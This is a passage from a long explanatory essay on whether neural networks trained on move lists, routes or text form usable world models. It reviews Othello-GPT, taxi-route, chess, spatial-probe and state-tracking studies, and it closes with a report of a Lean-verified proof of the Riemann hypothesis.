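To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was at most four turns away. It was 0.167 when the destination was more than 60 turns away, even though the network encoded the correct starting intersection almost every time. Distant destinations produced continuations of about 85 turns, so 30 of them required around 2,550 successful checks. If each check failed independently one time in a thousand, only about 8% of pairs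 would pass. Vafa and colleagues had found that the random-walk network passes every time when the continuations are one turn long. They took this as a reason to use long continuations, but it also fits a network that encodes its starting position correctly and then makes errors in tracking its position along the route.

A high compression score can also mislead, because a model can give two histories the same wrong continuations. Very early in the training of a smaller network, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.404, even though fewer than 2% of the network's rides stayed on real streets.

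### Grouping states by their legal moves

Overlap does less damage than it would if it were random, because intersections with similar directions tend to have the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections by their legal turns, which gave 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for its own group than to the average for any other group. So when the network mistakes one intersection for another, the two tend to have the same legal turns, and the next turn is still legal. The network can then often recover the correct position from its record of recent positions.

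Other networks show similar grouping. In the last layers of their random-walk network, Baumgartner and colleagues found that places in the middle of the grid merged into one cluster, while corners and edges formed others according to the moves they allowed. Vafa and colleagues took such grouping in Othello networks as a sign that the networks relied on something other than the board.

The taxi network shows that grouping and a detailed map can coexist, so grouping by itself is weak evidence that a network doesn't distinguish the states. Grouping may even be a stage in learning to distinguish them. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training. After 3,000 steps, the directions already gave the correct set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections. By the end of training, they could identify 99.6%.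 This doesn't explain the wrong boards that Othello networks produced after fine-tuning, which may reflect a record that really was incomplete.

### How much the interference explains

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every turn and ran all three tests again:

| Test | Original network | With the position reinforced |
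|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn, distant destinations | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

Reinforcement removed about two thirds of the failures on the first test, a third of those on compression and a quarter of those on detours. This supports the explanation, since a network without a usable map would gain little from a clearer signal of its position. But most of the compression and detour failures remained, either because adding one signal at one layer is a crude repair or because something else also goes wrong. Other edits, which removed the interference at the moment of failure, cut the probability of illegal turns by a larger proportion, which favours the first possibility.

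Training matters as well. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. They also trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. With this extra goal, the reported compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid rides under heavy detours rose from 85% to 95%.

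These compression scores cannot safely be compared with the original 0.50, although they look better. When Beckmann and colleagues scored the same two networks with the 2024 code, they got 0.523 and 0.556, compared with 0.524 for the original network. On that code, the longer-trained networks completed about 78% of rides with detours, up from 63%. Their maps were no better than the large network's by most measures, but the longer-trained networks lost track of their position less often.

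### From bad directions to a missing map

Vafa and colleagues' tests use only a network's outputs. If a network tries to turn into a street that doesn't exist, the tests can't show whether its map is wrong or it is tracking its position incorrectly. They could establish that the random-walk network behaved incoherently, but Vafa and colleagues were mistaken to infer that its map was incoherent. Passing both tests wouldn't show that a network has a map either, because a complete look-up table would pass them perfectly.

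Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk network still made an illegal turn on about a quarter of rides under the harshest detours. These errors would matter to someone who wanted directions, even though layer 18 encoded the correct intersection. If coherence means treating equivalent histories alike, the network is only partly coherent, whatever causes the errors. Beckmann and colleagues accept that learning a map and using it reliably are different achievements. They suggest asking how well a network performs each part of "world modeling" instead of whether it has a world model.

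The reanalysis also depended on knowing the true map in advance. The researchers who found the map inside the network first had to label its activations with the true intersections. Vafa and colleagues began with the hope that a network trained on directions could provide a map of a city that nobody had surveyed. Nobody would have those labels for such a city, or for an unexplored area of chemistry, and researchers might have only the network's outputs to study.

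Examining the internals of the two networks trained on shortest paths confirms the original verdict. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in these networks met the standard that 99.6% met in the random-walk network. Edits to the encoded position produced the intended turn in about 27% and 32% of trials, compared with over 80% for the random-walk networks. The 2024 probes had found the current intersection in these networks more than 90% of the time, so the information was present, but the networks made little use of it. They also encoded the direction of the destination fairly accurately, which is often enough on a familiar route but helps little after a detour.

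Beckmann and colleagues did not examine the Othello networks. The championship network resembles the shortest-path networks, since it learned from purposeful play and fails after a single unexpected move. Its less accurate board record suggests that it has the same problem, but correcting that record just before an illegal move would test this more directly. If the network then made a legal move instead, it would have learned the rules but been applying them to an inaccurate record of the board.

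## What a game-trained model can show about models trained on text

Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves, but the dispute over stochastic parrots is about models trained on text. People who bring the Othello result into that dispute use three arguments, often without separating them:

- Next-token prediction gave Othello-GPT a record of the board that it uses, so it is false that such training can never yield more than surface statistics. This is an existence proof.
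- Text-trained models resemble Othello-GPT in design and training, so they probably represent the situations that their text describes. This is an argument by analogy.
- Text-trained models are far larger and learn from far richer data, so they should do at least as well as a small network did. This is an argument from scale.

The existence proof is by far the strongest argument, because it needs only one counterexample. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a 2023 post about his first results with linear probes, Nanda thought the original experiment had largely settled whether a model trained to predict sequences could form a world model. He was already convinced that it could, partly because researchers had found "induction heads", small mechanisms that continue a repeated passage by looking up what followed it the first time.

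Othello-GPT doesn't refute the narrower claim that next-token prediction on natural text never yields a world model. But a sceptic who makes this claim now needs a reason specific to text, since any argument from the training method alone would also apply to Othello-GPT.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with made-up probabilities shows how much more the result says about the general claim than about text-trained models. If H is a claim and E is the Othello result, Bayes' theorem gives the belief that a person should have in H after learning of E:

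P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)].

Let H be the claim that next-token prediction can never yield more than surface statistics, and suppose that someone gives it a probability of 0.5. If the claim is true, the Othello result is very unlikely. A probability of 0.01 leaves some room for error in the experiment or its interpretation. If the claim is false, the result is quite likely, say 0.9. Belief in the claim then falls to

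0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.01.

Now let H be the claim that text-trained models hold world models, with a starting probability of 0.3. If it is true, the Othello result again has a probability of 0.9. If it is false, the result could still easily happen, because a small network might learn a simple board game even if no text-trained model ever represented the wider world. With a probability of 0.6 for that case, belief rises only to

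0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

People disagree about this second pair of probabilities, and especially about the 0.6. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes only that one:

| Probability of the Othello result if text-trained models have no world models | Belief that they have them, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |

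Suppose text-trained models don't form world models. Someone who thinks the same pressures shape both kinds of network will then give a low probability that Othello-GPT would form one, since whatever stopped the text-trained models would probably have stopped it too. Someone who thinks Othello is an unusually easy case will give a high probability.

### The cheapest way to predict

In *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, a Spanish introduction to large language models, Gómez-Rodríguez (2025) offers a hypothesis based on an analogy with games. The best way to predict the next move in a game is to understand the game, so perhaps the best way to predict the next word is to understand the world that the text refers to.

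The weak point is that training keeps whatever reduces errors, whether or not it is the best way to predict. A language model may therefore learn a method that takes less computation instead of a world model. Nanda gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that was attracting attention at the time for playing legal chess moves. A chatbot could locate a knight by finding the square where its last move ended, without tracking the whole board. This fails only if the knight has since been captured.

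That shortcut is useless for disc colours in Othello, because one move can flip discs on the far side of the board. But keeping a record of the board uses a lot of the network's capacity, which Nanda estimates at roughly 128 of the 512 numbers in its activations. He guesses that text-trained models sometimes form world models, but only where these improve prediction a lot and the network is large enough to hold them.

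When it can, Othello-GPT seems to predict legal moves without first working out the complete board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues found positions in which the correct legal moves appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and these became more common as the game went on. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it apparently uses both the board and the shortcut.

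### How Othello differs from text

Othello is an easier case than text, which weakens the analogy. Its world is closed and the moves determine the board exactly, whereas most text leaves out nearly everything about the situation it describes. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) moves closer to the conditions of text by training a network on poker, where chance and hidden cards mean that a player can only estimate the true situation. The paper used simulated games because large, complete collections of real poker hands were not available.

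A network also needs only the board to predict random legal moves. No comparable state exists for text, where the next word depends on the facts and on the writer's purpose, style and audience. A model could get much better at predicting text by representing writers and genres, even if it represented the facts poorly.

The random games contain no errors, so every move is reliable evidence about the board. Writers make mistakes and sometimes lie, and a model trained on their text predicts it better by reproducing popular mistakes. True accounts by independent writers tend to agree, which gives the model a pattern to learn, but copies of the same falsehood also agree.

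Othello transcripts use a simpler vocabulary than ordinary text, but they leave more unstated. Each of Othello-GPT's 60 tokens names one square, while "bank" can refer to different things and "although" refers to no object. Text often describes a situation outright. A commentator might write that White has just lost the corner, or explain why a move is illegal, but an Othello transcript never mentions a disc's colour or a rule.

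Different names for the same thing may be less of an obstacle. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on a mix of standard Othello and a copy of the game with the square names scrambled. The directions that encoded the board in the two versions looked unrelated, but a single rotation at each layer aligned them with a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had learned the same structure under two vocabularies, and a model trained on text might similarly connect accounts of one event in two languages.

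The effect of capacity is harder to judge. According to Nanda, language models, unlike Othello-GPT, always have fewer parameters than they could use. This shortage might lead a text-trained model to form compact general representations, or it might leave too few parameters for a detailed world model.

Researchers have no complete answer key for text, as they do for Othello. This makes a world model harder to find but doesn't stop a network from learning one, so a failed search is weaker evidence of absence than it would be in Othello. Nanda adds that any world model in a text-trained model is probably one mechanism among many. A prompt could easily trigger another mechanism that contradicts it, so a few foolish answers don't show that the model has no world model.

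### Random games and purposeful writing

The most important difference is in the training data. Networks trained on random Othello games or random walks through Manhattan recovered much more structure than those trained on championship games or shortest routes. Natural text is more like the championship games, because people write for a purpose. They tell readers what is new or useful and skip what everyone takes for granted, such as the fact that a cup stays on the table when its owner leaves the room.

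Balogh and Jelasity point out that a network trained only on strong play has little way to tell illegal moves from legal but bad ones. If the best-known Othello network succeeded because it was trained on random data, its result would be just as likely even if text-trained models lacked a world model. That would justify a number near 0.9 in the first column of the table above, which leaves belief almost unchanged.

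The championship network also had far less data, and Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this was the real problem. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as the championship Othello collection had. The networks received each game as a string of characters, without a single token for each square. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe on it correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a probe on an untrained network.

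To test whether the network used this record, Karvonen erased from it a piece the network was about to move, then checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 41% were legal, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The result is less clear-cut than the Othello one, and the edit sometimes blurred the record of other pieces, but it is good evidence that a network can learn a usable record of the board from games played to win.

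The network also estimated the players' skill, which would not help it predict moves in random games. When Karvonen began games with 20 random moves, the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 70% to 17%. Strengthening the network's internal signal for skilled players raised the rate to 43%. Karvonen suggests that the network inferred from the strange openings that the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves. A model trained on text might similarly give a poor answer because the prompt resembles careless writing, even if the model represents the facts well enough to give a better one.

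Karvonen's result doesn't prove that the championship Othello network would have succeeded with more data, because chess pieces never change colour, which makes a chess board easier to track. A direct test would require millions of human Othello games.

Balogh and Jelasity report less favourable results for networks trained on human chess games, including one trained on 16 million games from the same public database. Their strongest opponent always picks the legal move that makes an illegal reply most probable. It provoked an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with openings from the training data. In games that began from random positions, the figure was 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. They conclude that the network had not captured the abstract rules, and that its reliability came partly from playing in positions similar to those in its training data.

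Their results don't show that random data is better, however. The network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move against the same opponent 97% of the time, even from familiar openings. Against an opponent that moved at random, it did so in 67% of games, compared with 11% for the network trained on human play. Some of this gap may arise because a network that plays well can checkmate a random opponent quickly, which leaves it fewer chances to make an illegal move. More data helped both kinds of network. As the number of random games rose from 500,000 to 2 million and then 10 million, the failure rate against a random opponent fell from 95% to 85% and then 67%.

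The quantity of training data seems to matter at least as much as its randomness, which is encouraging for models trained on enormous amounts of text. Networks trained on human chess games are a better guide to such models than the Othello network trained on random games, because their data is purposeful as well as plentiful. They suggest that a text-trained model could have a usable record of many ordinary situations and still be much less reliable in unusual ones. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, tests for this weakness by using a separate set of random games to check whether a network can follow the rules outside the range of human play.

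### Whether larger models must do at least as well

Some evidence supports the argument from scale. According to Singh and colleagues, earlier research found that Othello networks represent the board more strongly as they get deeper. Karvonen's 16-layer chess network represented the board slightly more accurately than his 8-layer one (99.6% compared with 99.1%).

In an example from Gómez-Rodríguez, a small Spanish version of GPT-2 continued a sentence about the Tower of Hercules, a Roman lighthouse in A Coruña, by placing it in Alicante, Palma de Mallorca or Catalonia. BLOOM, a larger model of essentially the same kind trained on about 200 billion words, put it in the right city and got most other details right, although its developers had not trained it to be truthful. But a model could learn a lighthouse's location from sentences that state it, which is much easier than working out an unstated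 situation from a sequence of events.

Language models differ from Othello-GPT in their task as well as their size, so we can't assume they will do "at least as well." A larger network trained on the same Othello games might well do no worse. But one trained on text has to handle a vast number of different situations, and some will be too rare for training to reward representing them separately.

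Chawla and colleagues found a small-scale case of this. They trained a network on equal numbers of standard games and games from a variant in which trapped discs disappear. Some sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. These sequences are rare in the variant, where only about 19 of 20 million games would still be legal in both at move 10. When they gave the network these shared sequences, probes of the fifth layer recovered the standard board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. On ordinary variant games, the network represented the variant's board well.

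Assuming the standard game makes sense for prediction, since that game is nearly always the one being played, but the assumption is wrong for a person in the rare situation. A text-trained model could likewise follow the usual meaning of a description and lose track of an unusual but possible one. More data helps only if it contains enough of the unusual cases.

The argument from scale also needs checking against larger models. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 solved all of their fully specified seating puzzles but usually failed to treat equivalent sets of clues alike.

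### Small models as test cases

Researchers have another reason to study Othello-GPT that doesn't depend on its resemblance to a language model. They can check a method against a known answer before using it where the answer is hidden. Li and colleagues hoped that techniques developed this way would eventually be useful for natural language, and Chawla and colleagues defend their own games for the same reason.

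The Othello work tested a general idea about neural networks. Many researchers suspected that networks generally represent facts as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can read. The original Othello experiment seemed to be a counterexample, because linear probes failed. Nanda reports that Chris Olah predicted that the two-layer probe was computing something on top of a simpler linear record, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the experiment, thought the representation was truly non-linear. Linear probes worked once the labels changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", which settled the dispute in Olah's favour. Karvonen then successfully used linear probes and the same kind of edit on a model trained on chess.

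Nanda acknowledges the risk that researchers choose a small model because it is easy to study and then learn nothing about large ones. He gives his own earlier work on the network that adds numbers and takes a remainder as an example, since he thinks it is not very relevant to language models. He calls Othello-GPT a plausible bet because, like a language model, it has to carry out many interacting computations in parallel. But he doesn't expect to find its particular mechanisms in GPT-3.

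Critics reply that Othello is a toy problem. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* places it between remainder arithmetic and the open-ended subjects of natural language. Chawla and colleagues concede that even their mixed games are far simpler than real text, which has many unstated rules. Gómez-Rodríguez considers the Othello experiment solid evidence that a network can model a toy environment, but concludes that it can't settle whether language models understand language, because human language is far more complex.

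This criticism is a fair objection to the analogy, but it does little to weaken the case for testing methods on Othello. If a probe misleads researchers about a board they can check, they have good reason to distrust it on text. A probe that works on the board may still fail on text, but researchers have at least ruled out one way it could mislead them. Nanda separates the analogy from the testing of methods. He recommended further work on Othello-GPT under the heading "This is not about world models", and wrote that the way to find out whether real language models have world models is to look inside those language models.

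## World models found, and not found, in models trained on text

Studies of text-trained networks can offer the same three kinds of evidence for a world model as the Othello research: information that a probe can decode, causal use of that information, and coherent behaviour. The Othello network trained on random games did well on all three. Research on language models has often established the first, sometimes the second and rarely the third.

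### Language models retrained on Othello

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They trained two versions of each model, one already trained on ordinary text and one starting from scratch. After training on the full set of random games, every version's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time.

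Earlier training on text often made Othello harder to learn, so any material about board games in that text evidently helped little. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 49% of the time if it had started from scratch and 74% if it had first been trained on text. A few models showed the opposite pattern. On the full set of championship games, for example, Mistral's error rate was 4.2% from scratch and 3.3% after text.

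The researchers then compared the models' internal representations with one another. They gave two models the same games, collected the activations F₁ and F₂ from the last layer of each, and looked for a linear map W that makes

‖WF₁ − F₂‖

as small as possible. In the supervised version, 1,000 games supplied matching pairs of activations, taken from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version used no pairs. Instead, a separate network learned to tell which model an activation came from, while W learned to make the two sets indistinguishable. Researchers had developed this technique to match up words in two languages without a dictionary. The final score is the cosine similarity of the aligned activations, which is 100% when they point in exactly the same direction.

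The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97.2%, with the highest between BART and Mistral. The abstract reports "up to 99% accuracy" in unsupervised grounding, meaning that a model can identify the right positions on a board without being shown one, but the alignment results contain no accuracy figure of that kind.

A high similarity means that two networks have organised the games in similar ways, but not necessarily as a board, because two networks that relied on the same shortcut would also align. The networks in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. It is therefore very unlikely that the networks shared an accurate record of the board and used it well. Plots of two models give better evidence of spatial structure, because the square whose representation was most similar to that of the most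 likely next move was a neighbouring one. Yuan and Søgaard edited no activations, so their study offers some evidence that this structure can be decoded, but no evidence that the models use it to choose moves.

The study also provides little evidence about what models learn from text. It extends the original result to more kinds of network, but the aligned networks had never been trained on text, and even the networks that had been trained on text learned Othello from lists of moves.

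### Early probes of text-trained models

Researchers were looking for world models in text-trained networks before Othello-GPT. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas published *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. According to Yuan and Søgaard's summary, the three trained language models further on artificial language tasks and found evidence that the models' activations weakly encode the state of the world described. Later papers cite the work mainly as evidence that such information can be decoded. Li and Andreas have since studied how a network computes these states.

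In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama 2. They trained linear probes that could predict latitude, longitude and date from the model's activations for the names of places and events. The representations improved through the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the network. This map led Ernie Davis to bet that the model wouldn't use its misplaced cities to answer questions about distance.

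A decodable map of the real world is weaker evidence than a decodable Othello board, because much of the map could come from surface statistics. People write about two places together more often when the places are close, so a model that had learned only which words appear together might yield a passable map. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that these word patterns encode geography, including a study that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

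Coordinates can be read almost perfectly from a network that may not use them. In the taxi network trained on random walks through Manhattan, Beckmann and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections their readout wasn't trained on, with an R² of 0.988 (1 is perfect). They had good evidence that the network uses its record of the current intersection, but they note that they didn't show it uses the coordinates.

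### Above, below and behind

Tehenan and colleagues probed a small version of Llama 3.2 and also tried to change its answers. They gave it short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the relations fit together as directions in space do. If they do, opposites should point in opposite directions and diagonals should be sums:

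r(right) = −r(left),

r(above and left) ≈ r(above) + r(left).

After the activations were reduced to the three dimensions that best captured the relations, the sums missed the actual directions for flat diagonals by 6° on average, compared with 67° in the full activations. The geometry therefore exists in a small part of the activations, chosen because it captures these relations, and most of what distinguishes one description from another lies outside it.

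To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues asked it where an object was and added the direction for a chosen relation to its activations just before it answered. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials, or 74%. "Above", "below" and "left" worked every time, "right" 79% of the time, "in front" 62% and "behind" only 5%. They suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

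These edits are weaker evidence than the Othello edits. Adding the direction for "above" just before the answer might only make the word "above" more likely, without changing any record of where the cup is. In Othello, changing one disc altered which moves were legal on other squares, and the network had to work out those consequences. A comparable test would describe a cup on a table and a book to the left of the cup, move the cup in the activations, and ask about the book and the table. If the answer changed correctly, the model would be using a connected picture of the scene. The study shows that spatial information can be decoded and has a limited kind of causal influence, but because the scenes were static, it doesn't show how a model tracks changes.

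### Keeping track of changes

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) gave language models a list of rearrangements of three or five objects and had them output the order after each one. (The Li here is Belinda Li, not Kenneth Li of the Othello experiment.) Tracking five objects this way is a useful test because, in theory, many other tracking problems can be translated into it.

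Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two and swap the last two. Step by step, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two swaps. A network can work out the effect of each pair in parallel and then combine them to get from ABC to CAB.

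Repeating this grouping in every layer doubles the number of actions covered each time. If a(t) is the action at position t, the activations there after layer l contain the combined effect

a(t − 2ˡ + 1) … a(t).

Seven layers can therefore cover 100 actions, since 2⁷ is 128. Li, Guo and Andreas call this the associative algorithm. They also found a variant that first uses whether the total number of swaps is odd or even to rule out half of the possible orders. After four swaps of three objects, for example, only ABC, BCA and CAB remain. The network then finds the right order by grouping.

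To find out which method a network used, the researchers changed the first action in a sequence, then restored the original activations from the start up to a chosen point, one layer at a time. If this brings back the original answer, the restored stretch contains information the network needs. The length of the stretch that mattered grew exponentially with depth, as expected from grouping. Probe results were also consistent with grouping, and the researchers found no evidence that the networks simulated the actions one by one.

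This is good evidence that the information can be decoded from the network and that it causally affects the network's output. Accuracy was nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length, then dropped sharply on longer ones. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that their tests can rule methods out but can't prove that a network follows exactly the one they describe.

Pythia models (a family of open language models) usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the variant with the shortcut if they hadn't. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, with or without earlier training on text. Networks that used the associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences.

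The result also makes the contrast between heuristics and general procedures in the dispute over Othello-GPT less sharp. A single network can combine a shortcut with a structured method, and it can track a long sequence in a few layers. If each layer doubled the number of moves combined, sixty Othello moves would need only six of the network's eight layers. But a swap has the same effect whatever the order of the objects, while the discs that an Othello move flips depend on the whole board, so a network can't summarise a group of Othello moves nearly as efficiently.

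Li, Guo and Andreas started with models trained on text, then trained them further by giving them the correct order after every action. Stories and news reports don't provide such step-by-step answers. The researchers leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

### Building a map from sentences

A model may have read about real places many times, a problem that a fictional town avoids. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) scattered 1,024 places with meaningless names over a square 100 kilometres wide. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing between pairs of places, and never gave it coordinates.

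The distances and bearings between all 523,776 pairs of places can be calculated from 2,048 coordinates, so training favors a network that works out something like a map over one that stores each pair. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the remaining distances with an average error of 0.11%. After training on 40%, its average error was still only 2.63%.

A two-layer probe placed towns withheld from its own training within 1.2 kilometres of their true locations on average, compared with 39 kilometres before the model learned the map. The probe had no other source for those locations, so the information must have come from the model. This is strong evidence that a language model can combine scattered sentences into a consistent layout. The researchers did not edit the model's internal representations, so they did not establish that the model used the layout to answer.

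They then trained the model on descriptions of shortest routes along the town's roads. It found the exact shortest route for 84% of new pairs of places, even though the training data had included routes to or from each of those places only in other combinations. To test how robust this was, Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that the model had got right and changed one important step in each:

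| Change to the route | Next road chosen correctly | Average distance from the destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 km |
| A different road | 12% | 27 km |
| A different distance | 59% | 20 km |
| The opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

The model recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned. It resembles the taxi networks trained on shortest paths, which also did very well until someone forced them off course. Along a route, probes could read the model's current position only to within about 3 kilometres, but the roads were 1 kilometre apart. If the model's own record of its position is equally rough, that could help explain its trouble off course, because the record would be precise enough to choose the right direction but not to determine which roads are available.

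Xia and colleagues could decode information from the model, and it answered familiar kinds of question accurately, but it did not navigate coherently. They trained it on sentences built from a few templates, and they acknowledge that it lost its general language abilities as a result. The experiment shows what a language model can learn from suitable text, not what it learns from the usual training.

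### Maps that models form but fail to use

Language models can also form a map of something new while reading a single prompt, without further training. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a small grid. They gave models a long list of these words, produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the models' activations for the words came to mirror the grid, a result other researchers had found first.

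One measure of this compares neighbours with all pairs. If hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbouring words and 0 for others, the score is

Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

It falls as the activations for neighbouring words become more alike.

The researchers first checked whether models could continue the walk. Four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2, reliably gave a valid next word when they continued the list directly. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the list from the answer and their activations mirrored the grid just as well.

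In a harder task, the prompt followed the list with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. The best results were about 40%, on a four-by-four grid. For rules that move only one square, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would be right about a third of the time. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so an inability to learn the rule can't explain most of the failure. The activations for the words also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the map is largely "inert", meaning a probe or similar measure can find it but the model can't use it for a new task.

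This is the reverse of Wu's example of a system that can use a map but can't make one. It also shows why the edits in the Othello experiment mattered. Training on millions of games rewarded Othello-GPT for using its board record to choose the next move, but the Gemma models had not been trained to use a grid of arbitrary words.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task perfectly when they received the coordinates. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so this evidence is purely behavioural. Written reasoning may offer another way to keep a map, since a model can record the layout in its own text and consult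 it later. However, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse without the reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better.

### Judging models by their answers

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. For example, "B is two seats away from C" and "A is in seat 2" leave the same two arrangements, because both put A in the middle. After either clue, a coherent model should accept "B is in seat 1" and reject "A is in seat 3".

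The researchers could not obtain the probabilities of individual tokens from every model, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible, and let it reason first. A pair of equivalent sets of clues failed the compression test if the model gave different verdicts on any of five statements. They ran 100 samples:

| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
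|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it treated equivalent clues alike in only about a fifth of cases, which is what the compression score measures. GPT-3.5 scored higher on compression, perhaps partly because it drew so few distinctions of any kind. (The paper's text puts every compression score at 40% or below, which is inconsistent with the larger Qwen model's score of 0.53.)

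The strict scoring makes GPT-4 look more erratic than it was. If its verdicts on the five statements agreed independently with probability p, the score would be p⁵, so a score of 0.21 implies p ≈ 0.73. Coin flips would agree half the time and score 0.03. An agreement rate of 73% is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

Beckmann and colleagues found that errors built up over long continuations in the taxi network, but that can't explain these failures, because each continuation was a single statement. A slip in the written reasoning could also produce different verdicts, and asking the same question twice would help show how often that happens. The results are evidence of incoherent behaviour, but they don't show whether the fault lay in the representation or in how it was used. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to the systems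 of late 2026.

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar unevenness when they described 100 simulated houses to thirteen models in eight languages. Some of the benchmark's questions covered simple facts about objects. Others required models to work out how the scene would look from another viewpoint, predict what an action would change, or list every object and its location. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89% of the simple questions in English but only about 23% of the viewpoint questions. Excluding models that failed the simple questions, no model in any language did even half as well on viewpoint as on simple facts.

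The contrast is especially clear in GPT-4o, which in English scored 93% (with partial credit) for writing out the layout but only 32% on viewpoint. Evidently, being able to state where everything was did not enable it to work out what would be on the left of someone facing the other way.

People did no better in a small trial with the same written descriptions. Native speakers of all eight languages scored 0% on the viewpoint questions and about 41% on the questions about changes. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that text overloads working memory in both people and models. Few people would conclude that the participants had no model of a room, so the same failure doesn't by itself prove that a language model has none. Models may fail for a different reason, though, because they can consult the whole description at every step of an answer. The zero scores in every language also suggest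 that the questions or the marking may have been too harsh to reveal much about people or models.

### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November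 2026).

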